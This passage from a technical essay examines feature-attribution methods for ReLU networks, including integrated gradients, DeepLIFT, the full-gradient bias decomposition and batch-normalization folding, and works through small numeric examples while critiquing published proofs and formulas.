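Both networks output 1 at (4, 1). With a zero reference, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives scores of 4/3 and −1/3 for the first network and 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients gives 4/3 and −1/3 for both, and gradient-times-input gives 4 and −1 for both, with an offset of −2. Sundararajan and colleagues object to DeepLIFT because its scores differ between the two networks, and training could settle on either version. They attribute the problem to ratios of finite changes, which do not obey the chain rule. However, the inequality they print to show this contains only single-variable ratios, which do obey the chain rule because the middle term cancels. The rule fails when several signals meet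 in one neuron, as they do here.

The user must choose the reference here too, and Shrikumar and colleagues recommend asking what to measure differences against. They use an all-zero image for handwritten digits, because the background is zero. For DNA they use either the background frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the scores over the copies.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau show how closely such methods resemble each other. If a method is complete for a baseline, linear in the model and gives zero to irrelevant features, then its scores for any smooth function equal the gradient times the difference between input and baseline, plus a remainder. If the scores also change only gradually with the model, the function's largest curvature bounds the remainder. They suggest extending this to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks slightly, but as the smoothing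 shrinks, the curvature at a kink grows without limit, and so does the bound. The remainder can therefore be large for ReLU networks, and its sum over the features must equal the whole gap between the change in output and the sum of the gradient-times-difference scores. At (2, 1) with a zero baseline, the remainder is −4/3 for x1 and −2/3 for x2.

### Shifting every input by a constant

Gradient-times-input has no explicit baseline, but multiplying by x_i treats zero as the absence of a feature. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested what happens when zero represents something else. They trained a fully connected network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so the values ran from −1 to 0, and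 built a second network to match.

The second network needs no training. If m is the vector added to every input, then replacing each first-layer bias b by b − w·m, where w is that neuron's row of weights, restores every weighted sum:

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

All later values are the same too, so the two networks produce identical outputs for corresponding images and classify 98.3% of them correctly. Their weights and gradients are also identical. Kindermans and colleagues reasoned that a reliable method should therefore produce the same heat map for both, a requirement they call input invariance.

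Shifting the small network's inputs by (1, 1) and adjusting its biases to compensate changes the gradient-times-input scores but not the output. The first hidden bias falls from −1 to −3, and the second stays at 3 because the shift adds and subtracts the same amount in its weighted sum. The input (2, 1) becomes (3, 2), where the new network outputs 2·2 − 4 + 0.5 = 0.5, as before. The gradient is still (1, 3), but the scores are now 3 and 6. They sum to 9 instead of 5, so the offset between the output and that sum is −8.5 instead of −4.5.

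In general, the shift adds g·m to the sum of the scores and subtracts the same amount from the offset. How much of an output comes "from the biases" therefore depends on how the data are coded. A shift of (−4.5, 0) would make the offset at this input zero. No shift could make the offset zero in every region of the small network, because the gradient is zero where both neurons are off, and the offset there stays at 0.5.

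In the MNIST experiment, gradient-times-input produced different heat maps for the two networks. The maps from raw gradients, guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients at ReLUs) and PatternNet (which searches for the input patterns that excite neurons) were the same for both. SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the input and averages the resulting maps, did not help, because the average changed whenever the underlying method's maps did.

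With an all-zero baseline, the shift changed the integrated gradients maps. In the small network, it changes the scores from 2/3 and 7/3 to −0.6 and 3.6, so x1's contribution goes from positive to negative, although the scores still sum to 3. The maps stayed the same with a "black image" baseline, which fills every pixel with the lowest value in the dataset. The shift lowers that value from 0 to −1 along with the data, so the difference between image and baseline doesn't change.

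Kindermans and colleagues then showed that the black-image baseline also fails when the added shift is a checkerboard instead of uniform. This baseline sets every pixel to the lowest value in the dataset, so it cannot match a shift that varies from pixel to pixel. The checkerboard appeared in the heat maps of gradient-times-input and of integrated gradients with every baseline they tried. Adding the same checkerboard to the old baseline would recover the old scores exactly.

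They also tested deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output back through the layers and compares each neuron's input with a reference point. Its maps changed under both shifts when the reference point was zero. The maps stayed the same with PatternAttribution, which derives the reference point from the covariance between a neuron's input and its output, because adding a constant doesn't change that covariance.

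A shift can produce scores chosen in advance. Under gradient-times-input, feature i gets the score s_i when (x_i + m_i)g_i = s_i, so the required shift is m_i = s_i/g_i − x_i wherever the gradient is not zero. In the small network, a shift of (8, −1) changes the scores at (2, 1) to 10 and 0, with an offset of −9.5. Kindermans and colleagues used this formula to put a hand-drawn cat into the explanation of a digit. They limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. Of the attribution methods they tested, only PatternAttribution did not show the cat.

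Kindermans and colleagues call the altered scores incorrect, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. Zero means black in the original images and white in the shifted ones. MNIST digits are white on black, so gradient-times-input gives zero to the black background in the original images and to the whitest parts of the digit in the shifted ones. The two maps therefore have different baselines. Sarpong and Commey regard dependence on a baseline as correct behaviour, and as a fault only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their scores as the only right ones. Gradient-times-input makes both mistakes easy because its formula has no explicit baseline.

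### Can one score per feature ever be enough?

Srinivas and Fleuret argue that a better choice of input scores will not solve the problem, because no such scores can in general satisfy both weak dependence and completeness. Weak dependence requires the scores to depend only on the gradient and offset of the linear region containing the input, so they are constant within that region. The gradient has this property, but gradient-times-input and integrated gradients do not. Completeness, in their broad sense, requires some function φ that recovers the output from the scores and the input, so that φ(S(x), x) = f(x).

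Srinivas and Fleuret's proof applies their parameter count for linear models to a single region, where d + 1 numbers describe the network but there are only d scores. They conclude that two different affine functions must share the same scores. Since φ depends only on the scores and the input, it would have to equal both functions at every point of the region. This is a contradiction, because two affine functions that agree throughout a region are the same function.

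Having fewer scores than parameters does not prove that two different linear functions must share the same scores. With one feature, alternating the digits of a weight of 12.34 and an offset of 56.78 gives the single score 1526.3748, which encodes both. A similar code, with extra digits for the signs, works for any pair of real numbers. φ can then recover the weight and offset from the score and compute the output exactly. With more features, the first score can encode the offset and one weight, and the other scores can hold the remaining weights. This method is artificial, but it satisfies weak dependence and completeness as Srinivas and Fleuret define them, so the proposition is false as stated.

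The claim becomes true if we assume that the scores vary continuously with the gradient and the offset. No continuous map from d + 1 dimensions to d is one-to-one, so two different affine functions must share the same scores, and the rest of the proof holds. The assumption is reasonable, because nobody could read a heat map in which a tiny change in a weight rearranged the digits, but it needs to be explicit in the proof.

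For scores that simply add up, there is a shorter proof that needs neither counting nor continuity. Scores that are fixed within a region have a fixed sum, while the output changes with the input wherever the gradient is not zero. One could instead fix weights c_i and multiply them by the features, requiring

c·x = g·x + o

throughout the region. Differentiating with respect to each feature gives c_i = g_i, which leaves o = 0. Fixed weights therefore recover the output only where the offset is zero. Requiring c·(x − x′) to equal f(x) − f(x′) also forces c_i = g_i, and then fails by the same gap as gradient times difference.

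According to the supplement to Srinivas and Fleuret's paper, the conflict over differences from a baseline disappears for networks without biases, for linear models, and when the input and baseline are in the same region. Otherwise, an explanation that stays fixed within each region needs at least one more number than there are features. The offset can serve as that extra number, and the full-gradient decomposition provides one number per bias.

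### Objections from the reviewers

In the published NeurIPS 2019 reviews of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper, one reviewer pointed out that the definition of completeness excluded nothing, because setting φ(S(x), x) = f(x) ignores the scores and makes any heat map complete. The published definition closes this loophole by requiring one φ that works for all functions f and all inputs, so φ can't have the answer built in. It also forbids φ to be constant in the scores, although the first condition already implies this. Neither condition excludes the digit code. The definition in the supplement still lacks both conditions, which suggests that they were added late.

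The same reviewer objected to the example that Srinivas and Fleuret use against integrated gradients. Their function is x1 + 3x2 if both features are at most 1, 3x1 + x2 if both are greater than 1, and 0 otherwise. With a zero baseline, the scores for x1 and x2 are 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), 4 and 4 at (2, 2), and 10 and 6 at (4, 4). The ranking reverses even though x1 has the larger weight at all three inputs. But the function jumps between its pieces, which no ReLU network can do. The reviewer asked for a continuous example, but the published paper kept this one unchanged.

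A continuous example is easy to find:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) + 2 ReLU(x2) + 2 ReLU(x1 − 1)

At (1.5, 1.5), (2, 2) and (4, 4), all three neurons are on and the gradient is (3, 2). The integrated gradients from a zero baseline are 2.5 and 3 at the first point, 4 and 4 at the second, and 10 and 8 at the third. The ranking therefore reverses again, even though the objection was right about the example.

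The reversal may not be a defect. The two features affect this network's output separately, and at (1.5, 1.5) setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 2.5, while setting x2 to zero lowers it by 3. Integrated gradients gives exactly these amounts. The gradient correctly shows that a small change in x1 has the larger effect. The integrated-gradients scores measure the difference from zero, and Srinivas and Fleuret call them counter-intuitive because they expect scores to reflect local sensitivity.

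Another reviewer doubted that weak dependence is desirable, because it allows an explanation to change abruptly when the input crosses into the next region. Such jumps are in fact unavoidable unless the scores are the same for all inputs, because weak dependence fixes the scores within each region. Srinivas and Fleuret still present weak dependence as an intuitive requirement in the published paper.

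Integrated gradients usually avoids these jumps, but not always. For ReLU(x1 − x2) with a zero baseline, the straight path to (5, 5) lies entirely on the boundary x1 = x2, so the scores jump there exactly as the gradient-times-input scores do. Sarpong and Commey list integrated gradients as continuous without noting this exception.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a related conflict without counting parameters. If a method gives a feature a zero score whenever changing it within some fixed distance of the input has no effect, its scores can't always sum to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Their proof uses a step function, but the saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 also works. Its output stays at 1 near that input, so x must get a zero score, but the output at a baseline of zero is 0.

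### What the scores sum to

Sarpong and Commey call f(x) − f(x′) "the closest the field has to a universal target" for additive attribution. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT scores are meant to sum to this difference. Scores from other methods that Sarpong and Commey describe are not, and "complete" is used for several different sums.

DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over a set of baselines, so the target for their sum is f(x) minus the average output over that set, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back layer by layer and keeps the total constant, so its target is f(x). The full-gradient decomposition also sums to f(x), but only when the bias contributions are included.

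For the small network at (2, 1), where the output is 0.5, these targets differ considerably:

| Method | Baseline | Scores of x1 and x2 | Sum | What the sum equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | None stated | 2 and 3 | 5 | f(x) − o |
| Gradient-times-input with the offset | None needed | 2 and 3, plus −4.5 | 0.5 | f(x) |
| Integrated gradients or DeepLIFT | (0, 0) | 2/3 and 7/3 | 3 | f(x) − f(0, 0) |
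| Integrated gradients or DeepLIFT | (2, 0) | 0 and 3 | 3 | f(x) − f(2, 0) |
| DeepSHAP | (0, 0) and (−1, 1) | 5/6 and 7/6 | 2 | f(x) minus the average baseline output, −1.5 |

Even careful authors confuse the output f(x) with its difference from the baseline output. Kindermans and colleagues define completeness as a sum approximately equal to the output, and give integrated gradients as an example, although its scores sum to the difference. Sarpong and Commey first state that layer-wise relevance propagation conserves f(x), then group it with methods whose scores sum to the difference. They correctly explain that the full-gradient total differs from f(x) − f(0) because it includes the biases' contribution at zero, but their summary table calls the method complete "vs. 0 baseline". In the small network, the full-gradient total is 0.5 and the difference from the zero baseline is 3.

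The same table lists gradient-times-input as complete "only if linear". This is too strict for ReLU networks without biases, where the scores sum to the output even though the function is not linear. For a linear model with a constant term, the scores sum only to the difference between the output and the output at a zero baseline. In their reporting checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to state the baseline and the exact output they are explaining, which is enough to work out what the scores should sum to for integrated gradients or DeepLIFT. For DeepSHAP, readers also need the average output over the references, since adding or removing a single reference can change the expected sum.

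## Dividing the constant among individual biases

The offset completes the sum at any input, but it lumps all of a network's biases into one number. The full-gradient decomposition of Srinivas and Fleuret separates them:

f(x) = Σ x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ b_k · ∂f/∂b_k

The first sum adds the gradient-times-input scores of all the input features. The second adds the bias contributions of all the biases and equals the offset. Each bias contribution is a bias multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to that bias.

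In the small network at (2, 1), the derivatives with respect to the three biases are 2, −1 and 1, which gives the contributions −2, −3 and 0.5 found earlier.

### Why the sum is exact

The proof gives each bias an extra input u_k that always equals 1, so that the bias becomes an ordinary weight on that input. The small network turns into

2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − u1) − ReLU(x1 − x2 + 3u2) + 0.5u3

This function contains no constants, so multiplying all the x's and u's by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Euler's identity then applies to the enlarged list of inputs:

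f = Σ x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ u_k · ∂f/∂u_k

The last step is to replace u_k by b_k in the second sum. The two enter the network only as the product b_k u_k. Let m_k be the derivative of the output with respect to this product. Then ∂f/∂u_k = b_k m_k and ∂f/∂b_k = u_k m_k, so u_k · ∂f/∂u_k and b_k · ∂f/∂b_k both equal b_k u_k m_k, which completes the proof. The proof uses only the homogeneity of the enlarged function, which is linear only within a region, although Srinivas and Fleuret call it linear.

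If only the biases' total contribution matters, one extra input shared by all of them is enough. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) appends a 1 to the input, adds the biases to each weight matrix as an extra column, and adds a bottom row that copies the 1 to the next layer. The backward pass through the transposed matrices then sums the biases' contributions in the last coordinate.

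The sum must include the bias contributions once, not once per feature. Sarpong and Commey give a formula that adds the bias contributions of all layers to each feature's score, and they state that the resulting scores sum to the output. Taken literally, the formula gives scores of 2 − 4.5 = −2.5 and 3 − 4.5 = −1.5 at (2, 1), which sum to −4, but the output is 0.5.

### One backward pass

Backpropagation to the input computes the derivative of the output with respect to every neuron's weighted sum along the way. Each weighted sum includes its bias with a coefficient of 1, so the derivative with respect to the bias is the same. One backward pass therefore gives the input gradient and all the m_k, leaving only the multiplication by the biases. Training software also computes bias derivatives, but it differentiates the loss and combines the results over a batch of examples. For an explanation,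 the backward pass has to start from one logit of one input.

The rate m_k depends on the input only through the gates, so every bias contribution is constant within a region:

| Neurons on | First hidden bias (−1) | Second hidden bias (3) | Output bias (0.5) | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −2 | −3 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| First only | −2 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Second only | 0 | −3 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
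| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Within a region, any change in the output therefore appears entirely in the scores of the input features.

### One convolutional bias, many contributions

A convolutional filter applies the same weights and bias at every position of an image. The bias is a single number, but the network adds it to many weighted sums, each with its own gate and its own effect on the output.

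Suppose a filter adds two neighbouring pixels and subtracts 2. On the row of pixels (1, 0, 3, 2), it gives −1, 1 and 3 before the ReLU. If the output layer weights the three neurons by 1, 3 and 2, the output is 3·1 + 2·3 = 9. The bias of −2 contributes 0 at the first position, where the neuron is off, −6 at the second and −4 at the third, for a total of −10. The gradient-times-input scores of the pixels are 0, 0, 15 and 4, which sum to 19. Adding the bias contributions gives the output, 19 − 10 = 9.

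The contributions 0, −6 and −4 form a map with one value per position. A NeurIPS reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper remarked that the biases carry no spatial information, but their gradients do. To compute the map, a program must take the derivative with respect to each weighted sum, because the derivative with respect to the shared bias, which is 5, is already summed over the positions.

Srinivas and Fleuret write that each value in such a map depends only on the pixels in the filter's window at that position. This holds in the example because only a weighted sum follows the filter. In a deeper network, each value also depends on which later neurons are on. Suppose the example's output y passes through another neuron, ReLU(y − 10). Since y is 9, this neuron is off and all three contributions are zero. Raising the last pixel from 2 to 3 increases y to 11 and switches the neuron on.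 The contribution at the second position is then −6 again, although its window covers only the second and third pixels.

### Starting from a hidden layer

Like the split into scores and offset, the full-gradient decomposition can start at any layer. Grabska-Barwińska multiplies each neuron's output by the derivative of the logit with respect to it, which gives the neuron's activity contribution. The activity contributions of layer l and the bias contributions of all later layers sum to the logit. For the two-layer network 4 ReLU(3 ReLU(x + 2) − 5) + 1 at x = 1, this gives three decompositions of the output, 17:

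| Starting point | Value times derivative | Later bias contributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1·12 = 12 | 24 − 20 + 1 | 17 |
| First hidden neuron | 3·12 = 36 | −20 + 1 | 17 |
| Second hidden neuron | 4·4 = 16 | 1 | 17 |

From each row to the next, the product in the second column changes by exactly the bias contribution that drops out of the third column. It rises by 24 across the first hidden layer and falls by 20 across the second. A program can therefore compute any layer's total bias contribution without reading the biases, by subtracting the product before the layer from the product after it.

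Grabska-Barwińska applies this to VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, using a photograph of a gazelle that scores 23.7 for the class "gazelle". Every layer gives an exact decomposition of the output, although Srinivas and Fleuret had written that theirs was, to the best of their knowledge, the only exact representation besides the network's own formula. For example, the decomposition for layer 6 adds that layer's activity contributions to the bias contributions of layers 7 to 16.

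An activity contribution includes the effect of earlier biases. At (2, 1), the hidden neurons of the small network have activity contributions of 4 and −4. The first is the sum of 6 from the input and −2 from the neuron's bias, and the second is the sum of −1 from the input and −3 from the neuron's bias.

This matters when gradient-times-input is extended to hidden neurons. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) first assigns parts of a neuron's contribution to the pixels, then defines the contribution as the sum of these parts, so the parts add up to it by definition. But if each part is a pixel's value times the derivative along the paths through that neuron, the neurons' contributions at (2, 1) are 6 and −1. Their sum is 5, the same as for the gradient-times-input scores, and still differs from the output by the offset.

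### Relevance propagation and the question of priority

Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older attribution method, gives the same numbers if biases receive a share. It divides the output among the terms of the last weighted sum in proportion to their size, then repeats this for each neuron, layer by layer.

At (2, 1), the output of 0.5 is the sum of 4 from the first hidden neuron, −4 from the second and 0.5 from the output bias. The first neuron's weighted sum of 2 consists of 2 from x1, 1 from x2 and −1 from its bias. Dividing its contribution of 4 in the same proportions gives them 4, 2 and −2. The second neuron's weighted sum of 4 consists of 2 from x1, −1 from x2 and 3 from its bias, so dividing −4 gives them −2, 1 and −3. In total, x1 gets 2, x2 gets 3, and the biases of the first neuron, the second neuron and the output get −2, −3 and 0.5.

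The agreement holds in general because a neuron's relevance is its output times the derivative of the logit with respect to that output. The rule divides this relevance by the neuron's weighted sum, which equals its output for an active ReLU, so the output cancels and only weights and derivatives remain. This cancellation requires the weighted sum to include the bias. Without the output bias, the first step of the example would divide by 4 − 4 = 0.

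Shrikumar and colleagues proved the equivalence in *Not Just A Black Box*, provided the denominators include the biases. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) proved it in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* for networks with ReLUs and max pooling by treating each bias as the weight of an input neuron fixed at 1. Sarpong and Commey mention the equivalence only for networks without biases, which is narrower than necessary. Armenta notes that the relevance reaching the input features equals the logit minus the total bias contribution.

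The idea of scoring biases as inputs thus predates Srinivas and Fleuret. Shrikumar and colleagues also used it in the DeepLIFT paper's ReLU(x − 10) example. A NeurIPS reviewer asked Srinivas and Fleuret to cite all three earlier papers. In the published version, they cite the two later ones and note that neither built an attribution method on the idea. Srinivas and Fleuret built one by treating the gradient and the bias contributions together as a representation of the network that is constant within each region and still recovers the output. Ruiz and colleagues derive the identity by multiplying out the gated layers and credit it to Srinivas and Fleuret.

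Scores that sum exactly to the output can still mix signal with disturbance. Suppose f = x1 − x2, where x1 is a signal of 1 plus a disturbance of 5, and x2 is the disturbance alone. The output is 1, but the scores are 6 and −5, because the disturbance dominates both scores and cancels only when they are added. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) attributes the noisy maps that relevance propagation produces to disturbance that remains in the scores in this way.

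### Smooth activation functions

The reviewer did credit Srinivas and Fleuret with one new idea, the implicit bias. Many networks use curved activation functions such as tanh, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. For an activation function σ, the tangent line at the current weighted sum z gives

σ(z) = σ′(z) · z + [σ(z) − σ′(z) · z]

The term in brackets is the implicit bias. It acts as a constant that the network adds after the activation function. Its contribution is its value times the derivative of the output with respect to the neuron's output. For the ReLU, the implicit bias is zero because σ(z) is either z with slope 1 or 0 with slope 0. Batch normalization layers also produce implicit biases.

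Take f(x) = tanh(2x − 1) at x = 1. The weighted sum is 1, where tanh is 0.762 and its slope is 0.420. The score of x is 1·2·0.420 = 0.840, the declared bias contributes −1·0.420 = −0.420, and the implicit bias is 0.762 − 0.420 = 0.342. The three terms sum to the output, 0.762.

At x = 1.1 the score is 0.671, the declared bias contributes −0.305 and the implicit bias is 0.468. All three have changed because the slope of tanh varies from point to point. The constant does not stay fixed within any region, so the decomposition loses the property that Srinivas and Fleuret call weak dependence. Piecewise-linear activation functions preserve this property. For example, if a function clips z to the range from −1 to 1, the implicit bias is 1 for every z above 1.

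The sum remains exact only because the implicit bias is defined as the remainder, σ(z) − σ′(z)z. This decomposition is also no longer the only natural one. Armenta replaces the slope σ′(z) with the ratio σ(z)/z, which equals the gate for a ReLU. Since σ(z) is this ratio times z, no implicit bias is needed. For the tanh network at x = 1, the ratio is 0.762, so x scores 1.523 and the declared bias contributes −0.762. These also sum to 0.762, but the score of x is almost twice as large as before.

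The ratio also has drawbacks. It changes with z even where a clipped function is flat, and it is undefined at z = 0, with no finite value possible if the activation function is nonzero there. For ReLUs, the slope and the ratio are equal, so there is no need to choose between them.

### A contribution is not the effect of deletion

At (2, 1), the second hidden bias's contribution of −3 matches the effect of including it. Setting that bias to zero lowers the neuron's weighted sum from 4 to 1 and raises the output from 0.5 to 3.5.

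At (−1, 1) the same bias again contributes −3, but deleting it raises the output by only 1, from −0.5 to 0.5. Deleting the bias lowers the neuron's weighted sum from 1 to −2, and the neuron switches off at 0, so only the first third of the change affects the output. Deleting a bias can also change the output when its contribution is zero. At (0.5, 0) the first neuron is off, so its bias contributes nothing, but deleting that bias switches the neuron on and raises the output from −3 to −2.

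In deeper networks, deleting a bias can also switch other neurons on or off. In the two-layer network at x = 1, the first bias contributes 24 to the output of 17. Without that bias, the first neuron stays on, but its output falls from 3 to 1 and the second neuron switches off. The network's output drops to 1, a loss of 16 rather than 24.

A bias's contribution measures the effect of a small proportional change in that bias. Raising the bias by one percent changes the output by one percent of the contribution, as long as no gate flips. At (2, 1), raising the second bias from 3 to 3.03 lowers the output by 0.03.

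The division among biases also depends on how the network is written. For any number b, the function f(x) = x equals

ReLU(x + b) − ReLU(−x − b) − b

At x = 1 with b = 5, the first bias, second bias and output bias contribute 5, 0 and −5. With b = 500 they contribute 500, 0 and −500, although the function is the same. Their total is the offset, which depends only on the function near the input and is always zero here. The individual contributions can change even when the function does not, so a large one need not indicate anything about the function. Sarpong and Commey list FullGrad, the heat-map method that Srinivas and Fleuret build from these contributions, as giving equal scores to networks that compute the same function. One of the NeurIPS reviewers assumed that it does not, and this example supports that assumption.

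### Do so many scores explain anything?

The first layer of VGG-16 applies 64 filters to images of 224 by 224 pixels, so its 64 biases alone make more than three million contributions. The reviewer who raised the question of priority doubted that such a list is useful. The reviewer argued that the outputs of all the hidden neurons would also "explain" the logit, and that the bias contributions lie somewhere between those outputs and a score per input feature. Most of the uses the reviewer could think of required scores for the input.

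Srinivas and Fleuret justify neuron scores by arguing that pixels matter in groups. A bicycle is still recognizable if any one pixel is missing, but not if a whole wheel is, and a neuron that responds to wheels could represent that group of pixels. However, a bias contribution measures the effect of a neuron's bias, not of the whole neuron, so a neuron with a bias of zero has a contribution of zero even if the entire output passes through it.

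The decomposition reflects changes that the gradient does not, such as a change in the output bias. If changing a parameter changes the output, at least one term of the sum must change too. Srinivas and Fleuret also assert the converse, that the gradient and bias contributions change only with parameters that affect the output. This fails in the small network at (0, 2). Since x1 is zero there, a small change in its weight in the first neuron changes the gradient but leaves the output at 1.5.

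## Folding batch normalization into the weights and biases

The convolutional layers in PyTorch's version of ResNet, a family of image classifiers with skip connections, have no bias parameters, but the network's offset is still generally not zero. A reply in the forum thread *Why does the resnet model given by pytorch omit biases* gives the reason: "The batchnorm layers handle the biases." A full-gradient decomposition of such a network therefore has to include the constants from these layers. Batch-norm folding makes these constants explicit by merging each normalization layer into a neighbouring layer, leaving only ordinary weights and biases.

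### Batch normalization in training and at inference

During training, a network processes a batch of examples together. For each neuron, batch normalization computes the mean μ and the variance var of the weighted sum z over the batch, and replaces z by

γ (z − μ)/√(var + ε) + β

Training adjusts γ and β along with the other parameters. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. In a convolutional network, all positions in a channel (the output of one filter) share the same μ, var, γ and β.

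When μ and var are computed from the batch, batch normalization is not an affine function of z, because both depend on z and on the other examples. Suppose a batch contains two examples with weighted sums of 1 and 3, with γ = 1, β = 0 and a negligible ε. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the layer outputs −1 and 1. If the second weighted sum rises from 3 to 5, the mean becomes 3 and the standard deviation 2, so the outputs are still −1 and 1. No fixed weight and constant can map 1 to −1 and both 3 and 5 to 1.

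At inference, the layer instead uses running averages of the mean and variance that it collected during training. All four numbers are then fixed, and the layer computes

s z + c, where s = γ/√(var + ε) and c = β − γμ/√(var + ε)

In inference mode, the scale s and the constant c are the same for every input, so a ReLU network with batch normalization still has a local affine map.

Even if the layer before the normalization has no declared bias, its output now includes the constant c. Take a neuron with a weight of 2 and no bias, followed by a normalization layer with a mean of 3, a standard deviation of 2, γ = 1 and β = 0.5. For an input h, the result is

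(2h − 3)/2 + 0.5 = h − 1.5 + 0.5 = h − 1

The neuron behaves as if it had a weight of 1 and a bias of −1. This bias is the sum of 0.5 from the trained parameters and −1.5 from the running mean.

A declared bias before the normalization would be redundant. It shifts every example and the batch mean by the same amount, so subtracting the mean removes it. In the thread *Use of BatchNorm1d seems to prevent some model parameters from being updated*, a user noticed that such biases did not change during training. Their gradients were about 0.0000001 or smaller, which is rounding error.

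### The two folding formulas

If the normalization comes directly after a layer with weights W and biases b, substituting Wh + b for z gives

s(Wh + b − μ) + β

The folded layer therefore has

weights sW and biases s(b − μ) + β

Each neuron has its own s, so folding multiplies each row of W by a different number. VGG and ResNet use this order.

If the normalization comes first, the layer receives sh + c instead of h, where each entry of h has its own scale and constant. The output is W(sh + c) + b, so the folded layer has

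weights Ws and biases Wc + b

Here Ws is W with each column multiplied by the scale of the corresponding input. Suppose the normalization layer from the example, with s = 1/2 and c = −1, precedes a neuron with a weight of 4 and a bias of 1. Then 4(h/2 − 1) + 1 = 2h − 3, so the folded weight is 2 and the folded bias is −3.

*Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues, 2020) and *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) derive both cases. The second paper calls the procedure canonization and also applies it to a network that answers questions about images. The first layer after that network's image encoder has 180 inputs, of which only 48 have passed through the normalization. The others are coordinates and an encoding of the question, so folding must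 change only the 48 corresponding columns of the weight matrix.

### Zero padding

Convolutional layers often surround their input with a border of zeros so that they can apply the filter at the edges. If the normalization comes before the convolution, the network adds these zeros after normalizing. The border pixels therefore lack the constant c that normalization adds to every real pixel, and a filter near the edge covers fewer copies of c than one in the middle.

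Pahde and colleagues give an example with a normalization layer that simply adds 1 to each pixel and a 2-by-2 filter whose weights are all 1. The input is a 3-by-3 image with a border of zeros one pixel wide, so the output has four rows and four columns. The constants that the normalization adds to the output are

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
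| Row 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Row 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Row 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The filter covers one real pixel at the corners, two along the edges and four in the middle. An ordinary convolutional layer has one bias per filter, so it can't represent this table. If the top left pixel is 1, the correct output at that corner is 2, but a folded layer with a bias of 4 would output 5. The convolution formula of Guillemot and colleagues also has one bias per filter, so it is exact only where the filter doesn't reach the padding.

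One solution is to store the whole table as the bias. Pahde and colleagues compute the table by passing an image filled with c through the original convolution. Another solution is to pad the folded layer with −c/s instead of 0. Normalization maps −c/s to zero, so the folded layer then needs only one bias. In the example, the padding value is −1 and the top left output is 1 − 3 + 4 = 2, which is correct. Each channel needs its own padding value, and this method fails for a channel with γ = 0.

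### Normalization before a ReLU

DenseNet, another image classifier, applies normalization, then a ReLU, then a convolution. Each block receives the outputs of all earlier blocks and normalizes them with its own parameters. An earlier convolution therefore feeds several normalization layers and can't absorb them all. The next convolution can't absorb the normalization either, because the ReLU lies between them.

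Pahde and colleagues solve this by exchanging the two steps. They look for a new activation function T such that normalizing after T gives the same result as applying the ReLU after normalizing:

ReLU(sz + c) = s T(z) + c

When sz + c is positive, both sides agree if T(z) = z. Otherwise the left side is zero, so T(z) must be −c/s. Call this threshold θ; written out, it is μ − β√(var + ε)/γ. If s is positive, sz + c is positive for z above θ. If s is negative, dividing by s reverses the inequality, and sz + c is positive for z below θ. So

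T(z) = max(z, θ) if s > 0, and T(z) = min(z, θ) if s < 0

If γ is zero, no threshold exists, but the unit then outputs the constant ReLU(β) and folding is trivial.

Pahde and colleagues' printed formula agrees with the derivation for positive scales. For negative scales, it passes z unchanged when z is below −θ, but the derivation requires z to be below θ. For ReLU(2 − z), s = −1, c = 2 and θ = 2, so the correct output at z = 1 is 1. Under the printed rule, z is not below −2, so T returns 2 and the output is −2 + 2 = 0. For ReLU(−z − 2), where θ = −2, the printed rule gives −2 at z = 0, which no ReLU can produce. The error may be only in the printed formula. Anyone who implements the method can check for it by comparing the network's outputs before and after folding.

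Once the activation function is T, the normalization directly precedes the convolution, so the second folding formula applies. The correct padding value is again θ, because a padded pixel must have the same effect as a unit that is off.

After the exchange, an off unit outputs θ instead of zero, and the folded bias of the next layer has to cancel its contribution. For example, with the normalization layer from before, 4 ReLU(z/2 − 1) has a threshold of θ = 2 and folds into 2 max(z, 2) − 4. At z = 6 both versions give 8. At z = 1 the unit is off and both give 0, but the folded version computes it as 4 − 4.

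In the full-gradient decomposition, the 4 is an implicit bias of the new activation function, because T has a nonzero value and slope 0 there. A program that counts only declared biases includes the −4 but misses the 4, so its total is wrong. Keeping the normalization as a separate layer, with one weight s and one bias c per channel, avoids this error. The decomposition is exact whether the normalization is folded or kept separate.

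### What folding preserves and what it changes

Folding does not change the network's output for any input, apart from rounding. The gradient depends only on the function the network computes, so the gradient and the gradient-times-input scores also stay the same. The total offset is the output minus the sum of these scores, so it doesn't change either. For the neuron with a weight of 2, an input of 3 gives an output of 2, a score of 3 and an offset of −1, both before and after folding.

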